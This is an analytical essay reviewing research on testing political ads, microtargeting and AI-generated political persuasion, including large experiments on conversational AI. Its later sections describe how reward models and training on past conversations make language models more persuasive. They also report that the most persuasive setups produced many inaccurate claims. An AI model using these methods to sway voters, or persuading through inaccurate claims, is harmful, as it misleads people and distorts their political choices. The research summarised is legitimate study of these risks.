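Testing would be much cheaper if a campaign could learn once what kind of ad works and then make more ads of that kind. Hewitt and colleagues had student assistants code the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, production quality, use of facts and other features that academics and campaign staff think matter. They then checked whether each feature predicted an ad's success in the 2018 races, the down-ballot 2020 races and the 2020 presidential race.

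Only one of 39 such comparisons gave a consistent result. In both groups of 2020 races, "pushier" ads, which tell viewers more bluntly what to think, did more to improve opinions of the candidate. Pushiness did not consistently predict effects on vote choice, and the assistants often disagreed about which ads were pushy. Together, the main features explained between none and a third of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election.

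Testimonials were among the features that failed. The AFL-CIO had made a testimonial the centre of its mail in 2008 after one did well in Ohio. That may have been the right decision for that leaflet, but it would have been a poor basis for a general rule. Michael Podhorzer, a former political director of the federation, saw the new results before publication and told Ben Smith that "nothing gets a big reaction in any predictable way" (*New study shoots down popular Democratic theories*, 2023).

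The evidence against general rules is weaker than it sounds, though. To count as consistent, a feature had to have a statistically significant effect in every election, and the effects of individual ads are small and measured imprecisely. A feature that reliably added a tenth of a point would usually fail this test. Campaigns also chose each ad's features, so an attack ad may differ from a positive one in many ways besides its tone. The archive makes it unlikely that any feature has a large, dependable effect, but a much bigger archive might reveal small ones.

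Findings about a particular ad seem to hold for longer than findings about a type of ad. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart. The ads that did better in the first test also tended to do better in the second. Someone who keeps records of past tests can therefore probably reuse a winning ad within the same election season, but has less reason to trust a theory of why it won.

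### Do presidential ads differ at all?

An earlier study, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), seems to contradict the claim that campaigns gain from testing. For 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the researchers showed current presidential ads to national samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people recruited by the polling company YouGov. They tested 49 ads in 59 experiments with 34,000 people in all. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7. The ads' effects varied, but not clearly more than chance would explain (P = 0.07). The researchers concluded that effectiveness varies little from ad to ad or from person to person, and advised caution about expensive efforts to tailor ads.

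The two sets of numbers hardly conflict. Coppock and colleagues estimated a spread of about 2 points, which is larger than any in the Swayable archive, but their estimate is very imprecise. In a typical week, they divided 1,000 people into four groups of 250. On a yes-or-no vote, the standard error of each ad's effect would be about 4.5 points, or 2.2 points if background questions explained three quarters of the variance. A true spread of 0.3 points, as in the 2020 presidential race, would be undetectable with errors that large. The average effects are also almost the same, at 0.7 points in 2016 and 0.8 in 2020.

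Alexander Coppock is an author of both articles, which use similar data to address different questions. The 2016 project looked for ads, audiences or moments with large effects and found little sign of them. The Swayable analysis is about whether small differences between ads are worth paying to find. They can be when millions of people will see the ad, even if no ad has a large effect on anyone.

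### From test scores to votes

Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of testing by simulating Senate campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million. They assumed that ads of average quality gain one net vote for every $200 spent, based on earlier research on television advertising. Practitioners estimated that each additional ad costs $15,000 to produce, on top of the $2.50 per respondent. For each possible number of ads and respondents, they simulated 10,000 tests, had the campaign run the ad it would choose based on each test, and calculated how many votes it would gain by spending its remaining money on that ad.

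With a ratio of 0.51, the best share of the media budget to spend on producing and testing alternatives was 10 to 13 percent. The best share was 13 to 17 percent with a ratio of 1.01, and zero with nearly identical ads. Testing won an extra 1,581 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197 for a campaign with $5 million.

As a rough calculation, suppose the $1 million campaign spends $75,000 producing five ads and $45,000 testing them on 18,000 respondents. Spending the remaining $880,000 on airtime would gain 4,400 votes with an average ad. If the average effect is 1.2 points and the other assumptions are as before, the ad that tests best should be about 52 percent more persuasive than average and gain about 6,700 votes. A campaign that skipped testing and spent the whole $1 million on airtime would gain 5,000.

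A $5 million campaign that spends the same share on testing can afford to test 20 ads on 120,000 respondents. It has more ads to choose from and measures each one more precisely, so the ad it picks should be about 88 percent better than average. Its remaining $4.4 million wins about 41,300 votes, compared with 25,000 for the full budget without testing. These gains, about 1,700 votes in the earlier example and 16,300 here, are slightly higher than those in the published simulations.

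The result depends heavily on the ratio. If the ratio is 0.40, as it was for vote choice in 2020, the same two testing plans still gain about 1,100 and 11,500 votes, but these gains are about a third smaller. Production costs also matter, and language models may reduce them, though they do not make real respondents cheaper.

### Why testing favours the rich

Finding a good ad costs the same whether the campaign shows it to ten thousand people or ten million. A campaign with five times the money would gain five times as many votes from the same winning ad, because it can show the ad five times as often. It can also afford a better test. In the published simulations, these two advantages gave the larger campaign almost ten times the gain. At a ratio of 0.51, the largest campaigns paid around $50 less per vote than the smallest.

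Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections. A rich campaign can already buy more advertising than a poor one, and testing makes each dollar of it more effective. This mechanism is convincing, but the simulations may overstate its effect on who wins. They model one campaign at a time, and if both sides test, some of their gains cancel out. Parties can also pay for tests for candidates who can't afford their own. Smith reported that Swayable worked for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee in 2020 and 2022 and was to lead its message testing in 2024. Shared tests help most with messages that many candidates can use, and less with ads about one candidate's record.

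Testing is already common in well-funded races. Swayable tested ads in 20 percent of the House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups in 2018 and in 56 percent of those rated as toss-ups in 2022. These figures exclude testing by its competitors. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, the company says it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

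### Who profits from the finding?

The Swayable analysis has eight authors, four of whom have a financial interest in the company, including its founders, James Slezak and Valerie Coffman. Luke Hewitt, the lead author, worked there for part of 2020. He and another author, Ben Tappin, founded an organisation that does public opinion research. The analysis advises campaigns to spend a tenth of their media budgets on testing, which is good for Swayable's business.

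The writer Matthew Yglesias made a similar objection to Smith. Yglesias argues that Democrats should mostly take popular positions and talk about them. He pointed out that a company can more easily sell a group a way to make its existing ideas win than advice to say popular things.

The estimates are hard to dismiss on these grounds. Swayable's staff ran the experiments, but the other four authors analysed the raw data under an agreement that let them publish whatever they found. They filed their analysis plans in advance, although they departed from them in places, and they published the data. A company trying to sell tests would also have no reason to invent the small spreads for 2020. The budget advice deserves more suspicion than the spreads, because it relies on the ratio of 0.51 and on an assumption about real campaigns that cannot be checked with Swayable's surveys.

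### Do survey winners win in the field?

The simulations already account for ads having much smaller effects on television than in a survey, because the $200-per-vote figure comes from research on real campaigns. They also rely on the untested assumption that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion.

The assumption has some indirect support. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Daniel O'Keefe, who found that the messages that persuade best in surveys also tend to change behaviour most. They also cite work by Coppock and Donald Green, who found that laboratory and field experiments mostly agree. Neither compared large numbers of political ads in both settings. Estimates of how much effects shrink on average are also often guesswork. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to guess how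 much of a video's 16-point effect on opinion in a survey would remain a day after people saw it as a YouTube ad.

The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. Testing can be worth its cost even if surveys are fairly poor guides to ads' effects in the field, but the published gains would then be much too high. In the rough calculation above, the gain depends on the correlation between an ad's effect in the survey and its effect in the field. If ads' effects vary as much in the field, relative to their average, as they do in surveys, the $1 million campaign breaks even at a correlation of about 0.26, and the $5 million campaign at about 0.16. At a correlation of 0.5, the smaller campaign would gain about 550 votes instead of 1,700.

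### Effects that fade before election day

Time may be the more serious problem, because a campaign needs the effect to last until people vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In the existing experiments where campaigns reached voters within two months of a general election, the estimated average effect was 0.13 points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points, so even the upper end was about one vote for every 180 people contacted.

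Contact earlier in the year often seemed to work, but the effect later disappeared. Four of the experiments measured opinion soon after early contact and again closer to the election. In three cases, similar contact was also tested late in the campaign. The effects are in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
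| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Door-to-door canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Door-to-door canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Rick Perry's campaign ran the Texas ads in 2006. Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The standard errors in the other two columns range from 1.4 to 3.4 points, so any one of these campaigns might have kept a point or two of its early gain. The case for decay is strong because the results from all four campaigns agree.

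Kalla and Broockman think early messages work because voters have not yet heard much else. As the election approaches, people hear from both sides and fall back on their party, so the early effect fades and new messages achieve little. Persuasion was easier on ballot measures, which have no party labels, and the average effect there was about 3 points. They have much less evidence on television than on mail, phone calls and canvassing, since only two of the existing late experiments involved television ads. In the Swayable archive, effects on opinions of the candidates shrank as the election approached, but effects on vote choice showed no such pattern.

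If all ads fade at the same rate, a survey will still rank them correctly, but the best ad's advantage will be much smaller on election day than in the survey. With an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, an ad that is 50 percent more effective than average wins about one extra vote per 1,500 people. If ads fade at different rates, a test in spring may select one whose advantage is gone by autumn.

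Future Forward, the largest outside group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, produced and tested more than 1,000 ads, according to the television station KTVZ. It booked airtime in January to get good prices but saved its heaviest spending for the final weeks, because its leaders believed that the effects of ads decay quickly. Officials said the ads they chose were on average 35 percent more effective than those they rejected, according to a New York Times report quoted in Raw Story's *'A big bet'*. Presidential ads vary enough in effectiveness to make that figure plausible for effects measured in surveys. If the officials took it from the same tests they used to choose the ads, however, the winner's curse inflated it. Harris lost, but nobody knows how many votes untested ads would have won, so her loss does not show that the testing was useless.

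### Experiments on whole campaigns

Critics of field experiments complain that one leaflet or one week of ads is too little to judge a campaign by. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this criticism by studying an $8.9 million social media programme that the left-leaning group Acronym ran against Donald Trump in 2020. For eight months, Acronym withheld its ads from a randomly chosen group of voters in five battleground states. It drew on a pool of 536 ads, and the people it reached saw its ads 754 times on average.

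The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points was barely statistically significant (P = 0.036). Facebook could match only about 60 percent of the people Acronym wanted to reach, so the effect on those who saw the ads was probably larger. Aggarwal and colleagues used public voting records, so they couldn't tell how many minds the ads changed. Because they compared the whole programme with no programme, they also couldn't tell whether Acronym had picked its better ads.

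*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that removed all campaigns' ads at once. Among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, randomly chosen groups saw no political ads in their feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. Most presidential ads on the two platforms went to the parties' own supporters, and fundraising ads were the most common kind, so many of the ads were not meant to change votes.

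The result is compatible with the simulations, which assume only five votes per $1,000 of advertising. A Cato Institute brief on the experiment puts the upper limit at 30 net votes per $1,000. Even with more than 60,000 people, the experiment therefore could not rule out effects six times as large as those that make testing worthwhile in the simulations.

Comparing individual ads in the field would be harder still. Suppose the average ad near an election has an effect of 0.13 points and a good ad beats it by half that much. Even if adjusting for answers to background questions cut the standard deviation of people's votes from 50 points to 25, a campaign would have to survey more than two million people per ad to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

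## Does each audience need its own message?

Writing a separate message for each group usually adds little, because in most experiments a message that works well on the whole audience works nearly as well on each part of it. Choosing ads by one trait, such as party, sometimes makes them more persuasive. Adding more traits has not helped so far, and most large experiments with AI-written messages and AI conversations have found little or no gain from telling the model who it is addressing.

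### Stronger reactions and changed rankings

People who say that audiences react differently may mean that some groups move more than others, or that the ranking of the messages changes from group to group. Only a changed ranking is a reason to send different messages. Take two messages and two equally large groups, with invented effects in percentage points:

| Case | Message | Younger voters | Older voters | Everyone |
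|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Same ranking | B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changed ranking | A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Changed ranking | B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the top two rows, younger voters move twice as much as older ones whichever message they get. A campaign might use that to decide where to spend its money, but it should still send A to everyone. In the bottom two rows, sending A to everyone gains 2.5 points, while sending A to younger voters and B to older ones gains 3.5.

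With more than two ads, rankings usually change only in part. The correlation ρ between the ads' true effects in one group and their true effects in the other measures how far the groups agree. If the spread of effects is t in each group, the spread of the ads' average effects across both groups is t × √((1 + ρ)/2), because averaging cancels part of what is peculiar to each group. For a campaign that knew every ad's true effect, it follows that

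lead of the best single ad ≈ √((1 + ρ)/2) × lead of the best ad for each group

where an ad's lead is the amount by which it beats the average ad. At a correlation of 0.8, using separate ads increases the lead by only 5 percent. At zero, it increases the lead by 41 percent.

### Choosing an ad for each group

Tests of microtargeting need to compare the targeted ads with the single ad that works best overall, since a campaign could run that ad without personal data. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads for it. The two policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021, which is an immigration bill, and a universal basic income. The researchers then trained a machine learning model on the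 results to predict which ad would work best on which people.

In the second step, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to see the basic information, a random ad, the best ad overall or the ad that the model chose for them using one to four of their traits. Targeting by one trait could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Targeting by more traits, such as age, ideology and moral values, did not increase the effect further.

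The 70 percent figure is probably closer to the most that targeting can gain than to what a campaign should expect. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Under the formula above, two equally large groups could produce a 70 percent gain only if ads that did well in one group tended to do badly in the other, although this condition is less strict for a trait that divides people into more groups.

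David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling goods through Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting. Political campaigns rarely get such reliable feedback about attitudes or votes.

### Messages written for one person

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished ads, but a language model can write a new message for each reader. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts built a website that inserted participants' answers about their background and politics into instructions for GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words. Some participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their traits. Others got either a message tailored to traits they did not have or the best generic message GPT-4 could write. The table shows the effects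 in percentage points, relative to a control group.

| Issue | Tailored to the right traits | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On China and NATO, the generic message did significantly better than the correctly tailored one. The difference between their overall averages could be due to chance (P = 0.23). Each extra trait added an estimated 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance, and no single trait was more useful than the others.

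Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or its training on human ratings may have pushed it towards the most common opinion in each group, so that it addresses a Democrat as a stereotypical Democrat. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because better models could overcome the second and third problems but not the first. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they expect other experiments to find advantages from AI personalisation.

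Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had already reported such advantages in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in all, they found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched messages. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), the studies measured how persuasive people thought the messages were and how much they were willing to pay or donate.

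Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, a personality trait that involves seeking out new things. In their first two studies, 440 and 804 people in the UK rated the persuasiveness of ten real Facebook ads on a five-point scale. The researchers scored each person for openness and each ad for how much it should appeal to open people. Ratings fell by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other for each standard deviation of difference between the ad's score and the person's. The drop was 0.03 points for ads rewritten by ChatGPT and 0.01 for ads rewritten by the older GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

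Simchon and colleagues estimate that perfect matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch would. Here "persuade" means that someone's rating of an ad passes the middle of the scale, not that they change their vote or their opinion of a policy. The researchers defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, an ad could easily be rated highly without changing either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

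The effect seems to be repeatable. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three more studies of personality-matched political ads and found that the ads kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. However, Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reworked the data from a study of personalised ads and found that the effect of personalisation was far smaller than the differences between ads. On that evidence, a campaign would gain more by finding a better ad than by personalising the one it has.

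### Compared with what?

The two groups of researchers disagree partly because they used different comparisons. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, messages tailored to the right traits averaged 4.83 points and messages tailored to the wrong ones averaged 3.12, but the generic message did better than both. Without the generic message, their averages would have favoured tailoring. In the AI studies by Simchon and colleagues, each person saw a version written for people high or low in openness, and nobody saw a neutral version written with equal care. Those studies can therefore show that a matched message does better than a mismatched one, but not that it does better than a good general message.

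*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, also found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently brought in less than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in one of the two studies. The researchers think this was because the human writers in that study were addressing their own demographic group, while those in the other study had to write for several groups.

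Yale Alumni Magazine describes a survey about an invented candidate named Williams. Latinos who read that Williams would represent Latinos' interests rated the candidate about the same as Latinos who read a generic promise to the middle class. Non-Latinos who read the Latino message tended to rate the candidate 25 points lower on a 100-point scale than non-Latinos who read the generic one.

Campaigns often have to guess people's traits from voter files or online behaviour, so they will send some messages to the wrong people. In Hackenburg and Margetts' averages, a correctly tailored message beat the generic one by 0.4 points, while a wrongly tailored message did 3.1 points worse than the generic one. With those effects, tailoring gains nothing unless the campaign identifies at least 89 percent of people correctly. The gain in the largest experiment on personalised AI conversation was also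 close to 0.4 points.

### Conversations with and without a profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result in favour of personalisation. In the study, 900 people debated issues such as school uniforms online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

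When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22 percent higher, which could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4's results with and without the information was only narrowly statistically significant (P = 0.04). Human debaters did no better when they had the same information.

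The result is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. Each version of the experiment had only 150 debates, and the effect was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions. It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the information, since the researchers found hardly any difference in style between its personalised and ordinary arguments.

Larger experiments have found less benefit from tailoring. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, assigned 1,862 people to an experiment on immigration and 1,819 to one on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. GPT-4 either wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the person's survey answers, argued with them over six turns, or asked questions meant to help them find their own reasons to change. All four methods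 moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest test, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons the person had written for it.
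- They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with these answers and nine facts about each person, such as age and party.
- They used a second model, trained on the same information, to choose the most promising of several replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point. The model achieved 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and telling it to use facts and evidence added another 2.29. Telling it to argue from the listener's own values, a technique called moral reframing, made it less persuasive.

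The last two experiments are more consistent than they seem. Argyle and colleagues designed theirs to detect differences of two points, so it would have missed a gain of 0.43. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting a gain that small takes about 34,000 people per group. Personalisation may also add little in a conversation because the model already adapts to what people tell it. Someone who explains why they oppose a policy gives the model more useful information than their age and education would.

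*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives another reason to distrust favourable results. It describes three experiments with political chatbots in which a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But all those chatbots personalised their answers, and a fourth experiment that included chatbots without personalisation did not confirm the advantage. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) still calls the evidence mixed. That is a fair description of the evidence on whether personalisation ever helps, but the largest experiment makes a big general effect unlikely, at least for the models available in 2025.

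### What splitting the sample costs

A campaign that wants to find the best ad for each group has less data for each choice. If it divides n people per ad into g equal groups, each group has n/g people per ad, and the standard error of each average grows by a factor of √g. The number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. Four traits with three values each make 81 groups. Even if Tappin and colleagues had tested only ten ads per policy, their 23,000 participants would have averaged about 14 per ad in each group. Samples that small could by themselves explain why extra traits did not help.

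The table uses the earlier example of ten ads, 500 people per ad, a spread of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 20. The audience now consists of four groups of equal size, with 125 people per ad in each. The figures are the expected true gains over the average ad, in percentage points.

| Correlation between groups | One winner for everyone | Separate winners from separate data | Separate winners with partial pooling |
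|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

When the groups' responses to the ads are uncorrelated, separate tests double the gain. At a correlation of 0.5, they do worse than a single winner. The best ad often differs between groups, but the campaign can't identify it from 125 people. With ten times as many people, separate tests would do slightly better than a single winner at a correlation of 0.5 (0.51 points against 0.49) but still worse at 0.8.

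Partial pooling avoids having to choose between treating the groups as identical and treating them as unrelated. It lets each group borrow data from the others, by estimating an ad's lead in a group as

b × (the ad's lead in the whole sample) + w × (its additional lead in this group)

Both weights lie between 0 and 1. The first, b, rises with the size of the whole sample. The second, w, rises with the size of the group and with how much the groups really differ. In the example, b is about 0.16 and w is about 0.04 when the correlation is 0.5.

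Suppose two ads each beat the average ad by 4 points among older voters, but the first also leads by 2 points in the whole sample, while the second is average there. Partial pooling estimates the first ad's true lead among older voters at 0.4 points and the second's at 0.15. The first ad's estimate is higher because its good results elsewhere make it less likely that its score among older voters was luck.

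In the table, partial pooling never does worse than the better of the other two methods, but that assumes the tester knows the correlation and the spread. In practice the tester has to estimate both from the same noisy data, with only ten ads. The method also pulls the estimates for an unusual group towards those for the others, so more data is needed to show that a group really is different.

Without pooling, campaigns are likely to invent explanations for chance results. Testing ten ads in four groups gives 40 results, and about two of them would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none of the ads had any effect. Coppock and colleagues show how this could have happened with the 2016 ads they tested. If they had published only their significant weekly results on opinions of the candidates, readers would have seen one large success and three ads that backfired. Readers could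 then have explained what was probably luck by theorizing about the ads, the moment or the audience.

### Will a winner work somewhere else?

Testing on the wrong audience hurts a campaign in the same way as measuring the wrong outcome. On average, the winning message keeps a share of its lead equal to the correlation between message effects in the two audiences, if those effects vary equally in both.

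Political scientists say groups move in parallel when the same message shifts them in the same direction by similar amounts. The 2016 experiments support the idea that voters of different parties move this way. Coppock and colleagues estimated that ads moved Democrats' vote choice 0.6 to 1.1 points further than Republicans', with a standard error of about 1, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. But the average effect was only 0.7 points, so the data would also fit one party moving twice as much as the other. Similar average movement also doesn't prove that the ads would rank in the same order of effectiveness for both parties.

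*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Americans were about as receptive to arguments and evidence when they also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed. The sender may matter more. Argyle and colleagues summarise research by Coppock and others as showing that information has small but consistent and lasting effects when it isn't strongly marked as coming from a particular group. A message that worked under a neutral name might therefore fail if a party sent it.

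Swayable's *What Persuades Voters?* provides the most direct evidence on rankings. It compares how nearly 700 ads affected support for the 2020 presidential candidates across groups. The ads' effects correlated at 0.72 to 0.86 between men and women, between racial groups and between levels of education. Ads that seemed to target Black or Latino voters worked about as well on other people, and matching the narrator's identity to the viewer's did not help much.

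Age and ideology made more difference. Reactions correlated at 0.94 between people aged 18 to 24 and those aged 25 to 34, but at only 0.13 between the youngest group and people over 55. The correlation was 0.02 between the most liberal and most conservative fifths of voters, while moderates' reactions correlated at 0.67 or more with those of every other group. For two equally large groups, separate ads would increase the lead by at most 8 percent if the groups' reactions correlated at 0.72, and by at most 33 percent if they correlated at 0.13. Separate messages therefore make most sense for anyone addressing both political extremes, including operations that rewrite one story for opposed audiences.

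These correlations are less reliable than they look. Swayable had about 1,000 responses per ad, split among four age groups. With so few in each group, sampling noise would keep the correlation between raw scores below about 0.1, even if every group reacted identically. The company must have used a statistical model to remove the noise, and a model that assumes neighbouring age groups are similar would make them look similar. The contrast between the young and the old is plausible, but it needs to be confirmed with another set of ads.

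Results transfer less reliably between issues. Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), found that theories about which language suits which group gave mixed and unreliable results across issues, much as the features of winning ads change from election to election. Some newer claims that one message suits everyone rely on weak measures. The Nation (2026) reports that populist messages about the cost of living did best across groups, including rural voters, but respondents only said which candidates they would be more likely to vote for.

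There is little evidence on whether a message that works in one country or language also works in another. The main experiments described here took place in the United States or the UK. Personalisation added little in either country, but the experiments did not test the same messages in both. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025), a reanalysis of data on televised election debates, found notable differences between countries and demographic groups. Its estimates are upper bounds on how many people a debate could have persuaded, with large margins of error, and they do not show which argument persuaded them.

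A campaign entering a new country could start with its old ranking of messages and revise it as new responses come in, much as partial pooling uses data from other groups. The weight it gives the old ranking should depend on how closely the two countries' reactions agree, and measuring that would require testing many of the same messages in both.

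## Can an AI system learn to persuade from the results of past attempts?

AI systems can learn from past attempts at persuasion, but in tests on people the gains have been modest and have required a lot of data. In the largest experiment, a scoring model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations made small and large open models about 2.3 points more persuasive, and leading commercial models about 0.6 points more. The biggest improvements come from experiments that used other language models as the audience instead of people.

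### Four places to keep a lesson

A chatbot's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while people use it. It can therefore learn from a failed attempt to persuade one person, and do better with the next, only if the lesson is stored somewhere.

| Where the lesson stays | How it works | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Before each reply the model reads everything said so far, so it can drop an argument the person has rejected | Any user, until the conversation ends |
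| Notes for later sessions | A person or the model writes down what worked, and later sessions start by reading it | Any user with a saved prompt, a file or a memory feature |
| A separate scoring model | It learns from past attempts and their results, then rates new drafts so that the best one goes out | Anyone with many recorded results and a model they can train |
| The persuading model's weights | Further training on past attempts changes how the model writes | The developer, or anyone with enough computing power if the weights are public |

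Customers can also train some closed models through the developer's own service, but the developer can refuse. When El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried to train OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on election messages, the service flagged the job and rejected it. Giving a model notes doesn't require this permission, because they are just more text for it to read.

In all four places, what an AI system can learn is limited by the record of what happened. A transcript shows what people said, but not whether they changed their minds.

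### Learning from 56,283 conversations

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments on 76,977 people in the UK. They found little benefit from personalisation, but they mainly compared other ways of making AI more persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with a political view from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, though participants could stop after two turns and still be paid.

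A conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers followed up with some of the participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The researchers then used conversations from the first experiment to improve the models in the next two. One method was supervised training, which taught models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. The other was a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on successful and unsuccessful conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the reply with the highest score.

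The table shows what each method added, in percentage points. The last column is the change in the share of factual claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | +1.59 | Higher when later training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
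| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | +0.63 | Not reported |
| Supervised training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | Not reported |

Supervised training may have failed because a conversation's success depends partly on luck. Some people were about to change their minds anyway. A model trained only on successful conversations can't learn which of their features also appear in failed ones, whereas the reward model learned from both.

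Picking the best of 12 replies is message testing with a model scoring the messages instead of a sample of people. The gain therefore depends on how much the replies differ in persuasiveness and how well the scores match people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the reward model improved commercial models less because their replies were too alike. Writing more replies would help only a little, since the best of 20 should be 1.87 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12.

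The smallest open model in the second experiment has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Adding the reward model raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the small model had a version of GPT-4o choosing its replies, and anyone copying the method would also need the conversations.

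The most persuasive systems gave the most information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. Across all the experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81 percent of claims accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

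False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy is more likely a side effect of making so many claims. The combination of model, instructions and training that looked most persuasive moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and almost 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. The researchers chose that combination using predictions for conversations held back from the analysis, which limits how much picking the top scorer inflates its estimated effect.

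### Lessons that fit in a note

It took thousands of conversations to learn the lesson "Use facts and evidence", but anyone can now put it in a prompt. It may not work with a different model.

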